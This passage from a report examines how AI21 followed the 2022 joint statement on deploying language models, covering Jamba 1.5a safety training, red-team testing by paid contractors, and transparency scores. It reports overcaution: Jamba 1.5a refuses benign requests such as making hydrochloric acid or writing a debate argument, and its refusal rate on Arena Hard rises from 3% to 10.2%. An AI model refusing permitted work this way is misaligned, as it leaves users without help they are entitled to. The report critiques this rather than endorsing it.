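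AI21 wrote that it had made its attack prompts public. It cited its work with two AI safety companies, Haize Labs and Enkrypt AI, as their source, but reviewers at Stanford CRFM found that the summaries it linked to did not include the prompts. Researchers who want to repeat the experiment would need to find the prompts elsewhere or write their own.

The AI21 article on the OECD site also calls Haize Labs "independent". AI21 described its work with both companies to Stanford as "paid consulting engagements", and Haize Labs announced the project in December 2024 as a partnership to align Jamba with businesses' needs. Developers often pay for outside testing, which doesn't make the results wrong. But AI21 did not disclose the terms, so it is unclear whether Haize Labs could have published results that AI21 disliked.

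### Jamba 1.5a

In April 2025 AI21 and Enkrypt AI released Jamba 1.5a, a version of Jamba 1.5 Mini with additional safety training. They used a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. This method does not require a separate model to score the answers.

Enkrypt AI attacked Jamba 1.5 Mini to find its weak points, then generated training examples aimed at them, according to Shanen Boettcher, AI21's chief AI policy officer (*Jamba 1.5a*, 2025). In one example, the user asks how an assistant could reveal sensitive company data while sounding professional. The rejected answer begins to list the steps, and the preferred one is a stock apology with an invitation to ask something else.

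Enkrypt AI's *Advancing AI Safety* (2025) presents the model as aligned to AI21's code of conduct, but only 690 of the training prompts were tailored to AI21. The other 50,000 or more came from Enkrypt AI's general safety dataset. The two companies also did not report how Jamba 1.5a scored on the 60,000 attack prompts, which would have been the obvious way to check that claim.

Enkrypt AI ran its own safety tests instead. The table gives the results from Boettcher, along with scores on two tests of general ability and the refusal rate on one of them. Lower scores are better on the five safety tests.

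| Measure | Jamba 1.5 Mini | Jamba 1.5a |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 61.67 | 14.44 |
| Bias | 87.86 | 81.65 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics | 14 | 10.33 |
| Toxicity | 13.64 | 2.73 |
| Insecure code | 78.67 | 49.78 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 44.67 | 44.86 |
| Arena Hard (difficult user queries) | 43.4 | 42.9 |
| Full or partial refusals on Arena Hard | 3% | 10.2% |

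Harmful outputs fell by enough that the training very likely made a real difference. Bias hardly improved, and the insecure code score was still about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, at 24.44.

The gains may be smaller than they appear. Enkrypt AI, which AI21 was paying, found the weaknesses, supplied the training data and then carried out every safety evaluation. A model can improve on one company's tests partly by learning the style of that company's prompts.

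Boettcher also wrote that Jamba 1.5a "bests" GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku for safe business use. It ranked above both on Enkrypt AI's overall leaderboard, at 11th out of more than 125 models. But Claude 3 Haiku scored better on four of the five safety tests in the same white paper, all except bias.

The MMLU-Pro result weakens AI21's case for its loose targets, since the model produced far fewer harmful outputs without scoring lower on that test. But it fully or partially refused about 51 of Arena Hard's 500 queries, up from about 15. Boettcher attributes the slightly lower Arena Hard score to these refusals and presents them as deliberate.

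Some of the refusals look like mistakes. Jamba 1.5a would not explain how to make hydrochloric acid, a common laboratory chemical. Nor would it show how one user of a Linux server could steal another's password from the command line, which an administrator might need to know to prevent such thefts. It also declined to write a persuasive argument that the US Republican Party's positions on abortion and welfare are hypocritical. The tenet on political divisiveness would block this sort of request, but it is also a reasonable exercise for a debating student.

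The original Jamba 1.5 Mini stayed available. In April 2026, AI21's Hugging Face page showed 13,700 downloads for it, several times as many as for any other model near the top of the list. AI21 had known for a year that this model scored 78.67 on insecure code, the kind of weakness that the joint statement asks providers to document. AI21 published the score in a white paper about Jamba 1.5a, but developers who read only the model card for Jamba2 Mini, which builds on the same pre-training, would not learn that the problem existed or whether AI21 had fixed it.

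## Whether AI21 and other developers followed the 2022 principles

The joint statement doesn't provide for an auditor, so the closest thing to an outside check on AI21 is Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, and many of the questions cover the same topics as the joint statement.

### How the index works

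*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions about how a company built its main model, 30 about the model and its risks, and 36 about what happens after release. Two researchers score each answer separately and then settle their disagreements. The company sees the result and can correct or add to its answers before publication.

AI21 scored 25 out of 100 in October 2023, 75 in May 2024 and 66 in December 2025. In 2025 it came third of 13 companies, behind IBM (95) and Writer (72) and above the average of 41. It also scored highest of the six companies covered in all three editions.

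These three scores are hard to compare. In 2023 the researchers used only the public information they could find. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and AI21's report disclosed a great deal for the first time. This new information earned roughly half of AI21's points that year. The questions were the same in both years, so AI21 had become more open, but largely because the researchers had asked it for a report.

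The researchers then rewrote most of the questions for 2025, keeping nine, adapting 36 and adding 55. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) had said from the start, in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, that they would adjust the questions as AI and AI policy changed. Some questions also became stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. AI21's drop from 75 to 66 therefore doesn't show that it became more secretive overall.

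In 2025, AI21 disclosed less about training Jamba 1.6 than it had about training Jurassic-2 in 2024. According to Stanford CRFM's 2024 report on Jurassic-2, AI21 disclosed that it had trained the model for eight weeks on 1.2 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10²³ computing operations and at least 570,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. It gave none of these figures for Jamba 1.6. When Stanford asked for the size of the training data, AI21 gave the number of parameters in the model instead.

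The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into its answers. In 2025, AI21's final score was 19 points higher than its first, the largest gain of any company. On average, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose practices the researchers had to look up.

### Points for disclosure, not safety

A developer can earn a point by admitting that it lacks a safeguard. In 2025 AI21 earned points for saying it had no bug bounty (a reward scheme for people who report flaws), no responsible disclosure policy and no whistleblower policy. It earned another when asked how it prevents theft of its model weights, for answering that anyone can download them. By a rough count, a dozen of its 66 points came from saying that it did not have something or that a contract prevented it from answering.

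OpenAI received the same single point for bug bounties, but it does have a bounty program. The program pays between $200 and $20,000 per discovery and excludes prompts that get around a model's safety training, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

There is a good case for scoring answers this way. A customer who knows that AI21 has no bug bounty can take that into account, and a company that lost points for honesty would have a reason to leave the question blank. But as a result, a customer can learn very little from a score of 66 about how safe AI21's models are.

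AI21 lost points for giving no figures on training compute, usage or enforcement. It also lost a point on the measured effect of its safety training. It had referred Stanford to its Jamba 1.5 results and said the same process applied to Jamba 1.6, but the reviewers wanted results for the newer model. The missing figures on enforcement and safety training matter most for the joint statement, because they would help show whether AI21's safeguards work.

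### AI21's report to the OECD

AI21's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a second self-reported account of the company's practices. It contains AI21's answers to a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7 group of large economies. The OECD publishes the answers without scoring them.

AI21 reported that it has a dedicated risk team that logs reported issues, and that its staff receive regular training on its risk policies. It also said that it regularly audits how outsiders use its models. The audits would usefully add to what it told Stanford about enforcement, but AI21 did not say what they involve.

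AI21 avoided answering several questions. When the OECD asked how it reduces harmful bias in its training data, the company described its 60 tenets and its attack prompts but no method of finding bias in the data. When asked whether it reports incidents publicly, it replied that it publishes research and talks to competitors about risks. It answered four other questions with much the same paragraph. AI21 was more direct with Stanford, saying that it does not publish the results of incident reports.

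AI21 also cited "a top score" in Stanford's latest index as evidence of its transparency. It scored 75 in that edition, and the highest score was 85.

### AI21's record on the seven requests

| Request in the joint statement | What AI21 did | Evidence | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish usage guidelines and terms | Published both | The documents themselves | AI21, but anyone can read them |
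| Enforce them | Says it uses automated checks, human review, warnings and suspensions | Questionnaire answers, with no figures or cases | AI21 |
| Act in advance against harmful behaviour | Wrote 60 tenets, attacked its models and gave one of them extra safety training | Scores on attack prompts and safety tests | AI21 and two firms it paid |
| Document weaknesses | Warns of stereotypes and errors in general terms; its newest model card does not cover bias or insecure code | Model cards and documentation | AI21, but anyone can check for gaps |
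| Build diverse teams and seek broad input | Says it meets the OECD, two safety contractors and selected customers | A questionnaire answer | AI21 |
| Disclose lessons about safety and misuse | Published its code of conduct and safety test results, but no cases of misuse | Papers and questionnaire answers | AI21 and its contractors |
| Respect workers in the supply chain | Says it employs its own annotators in Israel on $60,000 to $150,000 a year | A questionnaire answer | AI21 |

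AI21 has most clearly followed the principle that developers should publish their rules. It also did substantial work on its models' behaviour, although almost all of the test results come from AI21 or firms it paid. The evidence that it enforces its rules is much weaker, because a company that had never suspended anyone could have given the same answers.

AI21's handling of training data seems to have improved. In 2024, two years after signing the joint statement, it told Stanford CRFM that it had not filtered harmful content out of Jurassic-2's training data. In 2025, it told CRFM that it scanned for toxic data and removed it. CRFM did not award the point for explaining these methods, because AI21 had named the steps without describing the techniques.

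There is little evidence on diversity. AI21 told Stanford that 60 people worked on its models, including 31 on training and eight on evaluation, but these figures do not cover their backgrounds. AI21 also consults quite a narrow range of groups, and its list includes no organisation that represents people its models might harm, such as job applicants screened by a customer's software. AI21 described its training text as 80% English and 20% "unknown", so readers cannot tell which other languages Jamba has learned well enough to serve their speakers.

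AI21's answer on labour was more informative in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 AI21 used an outside vendor for this work and said its contracts did not allow it to publish how the vendor protected its workers. In 2025 it said that all new human-written training data came from its own annotation team. The salaries suggest that these are ordinary technology jobs rather than the low-paid contract work that the request was probably meant to improve.

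However, AI21 listed no specific protections for its annotators, such as the right to opt out of a task. It also gave no information about working conditions at the firms it hires for testing, although the request covers outside vendors too. The pay figures predate the 2026 layoffs, and it is unclear how much of the annotation team remains.

### Which practices became common

The 2025 index is a reasonable guide to the rest of the industry. The table shows how many of the index's 13 developers disclosed each practice, based on counts by Wan and colleagues.

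| Disclosure | Developers out of 13 | AI21 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which uses are allowed and forbidden | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| Safety measures added during later training | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Results of risk tests carried out before release | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Measured effect of safety measures | 3 | No | Yes |
| Risk tests that outsiders can repeat | 1 | No | No |
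| Detailed figures on how much people use the model | 0 | No | No |

It has become standard for developers to publish rules for using their models. Klyman collected policies from 30 developers in 2024. Even xAI and Midjourney, the two companies with the lowest scores in 2025, earned the points for saying who may use their models and for what.

Developers still rarely publish enforcement statistics. Five of the index's questions concern acceptable use policies, including one on enforcement statistics. Anthropic was the only developer to earn all five points. AI21 earned four, missing the one for statistics, and OpenAI earned three.

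Companies probably publish lists of forbidden uses more readily than enforcement figures because a list is easy to write and helps a company defend itself if a customer causes harm. Enforcement figures require a working system to produce, and they can embarrass a company whether they are high or low. Wan and colleagues likewise found that companies disclosed most about basic matters that users or the law require, and much less about what happened after release.

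A company may monitor misuse closely without publishing the results, so a missing disclosure doesn't prove that it does no monitoring. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

### Cohere and OpenAI

Cohere declined to take part in the 2025 index. It scored close to the average in 2023, when the researchers relied on public information, but it has no comparable recent score. Cohere publishes usage rules, but it is unclear whether it enforces them better than AI21 enforces its own.

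OpenAI scored 35 in 2025, down from 49 the year before. In 2024 it had told Stanford how it used automated classifiers and human reviewers to catch violations, and how it then warned, suspended or banned users. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the document OpenAI published with its o3 model in 2025. OpenAI also got no point for a procedure for reporting misuse, while AI21 earned one.

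Yet OpenAI has published much more than AI21 about actual misuse. In February 2026 it reported banning accounts linked to romance scammers, Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). It also made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. AI21 has published no similar information about banned accounts or child exploitation reports.

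OpenAI therefore did better than AI21 at sharing lessons about misuse, as the principles request, even though its index score was barely half of AI21's. OpenAI also has far more users, which means far more misuse to find, and it has more staff to write about that misuse.

The joint statement may have had little to do with OpenAI's reporting. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they know about. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish transparency reports, and OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers January to December 2025.

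### Influence on later frameworks

Governments and industry groups have since published several sets of principles that overlap with the joint statement:

- In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks and report their models' limits.
- The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include OpenAI, issued guidance in 2023 on releasing models safely. It covers monitoring, restrictions on unsafe uses and the treatment of data workers.
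- In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised to define which severe risks would be unacceptable and how they would avoid them.
- The EU code of practice of 2025 sets out one way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the EU's AI Act.

The Partnership on AI's guidance matches the joint statement most closely, especially on labour. But the organisation had already published advice on the fair treatment of data workers in 2021, so it need not have taken the idea from the statement. The White House and Seoul texts don't credit the statement, and focus on severe risks and security rather than spam or biased text. The EU code is based on legislation.

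The joint statement was also rarely cited where a citation would have been natural. In 2025 the OECD asked AI21 which standards or best practices it used to assess risk. AI21 named the EU AI Act and the work of NIST, the US standards agency, but not the best practices it had helped write. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI said that it classified risks under its own Preparedness Framework.

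Percy Liang, who endorsed the joint statement in 2022, is one of the researchers behind the index. Wan and colleagues, who include Liang, trace their questions about acceptable use policies to social media platforms' rules and enforcement reports, and do not cite the joint statement.

Most of the practices that spread have better explanations than the statement. Some predate it. Researchers had proposed model cards in 2019, and OpenAI was already reviewing applications and limiting usage when it signed. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 then put language models in front of the public and made their risks a political issue. The White House commitments followed within eight months. Since then, the EU has made some forms of documentation a legal requirement.

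Customers and Stanford's index probably had more effect on AI21 than the joint statement did. Customers had prompted its code of conduct, and it disclosed its annotators' pay and its lack of a whistleblower policy in response to Stanford's questions. Staff at the three companies may have used the joint statement to argue internally for better practices, but that would be hard to trace.

AI21 also did not join three later government agreements that its co-signatories OpenAI and Cohere signed: the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code. When Stanford asked AI21 in 2025 for a complete list of its commitments to government bodies, AI21 named only the OECD principles. Wan and colleagues list AI21 among five developers that had not signed the EU code in any form by December 2025. The AI Act still applies to AI21 if it offers its models in the EU, and AI21 told Stanford that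 many of its users were there.

Signing the White House commitments would not have guaranteed better conduct. Of the 16 companies that signed, 11 had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protected their model weights, although protecting them was one of the commitments.

The three companies promised to update the joint statement, but they do not appear to have published a revised version in the four and a half years since June 2022. OpenAI has repeatedly changed its own usage policies in that time, but independently of the other two companies.
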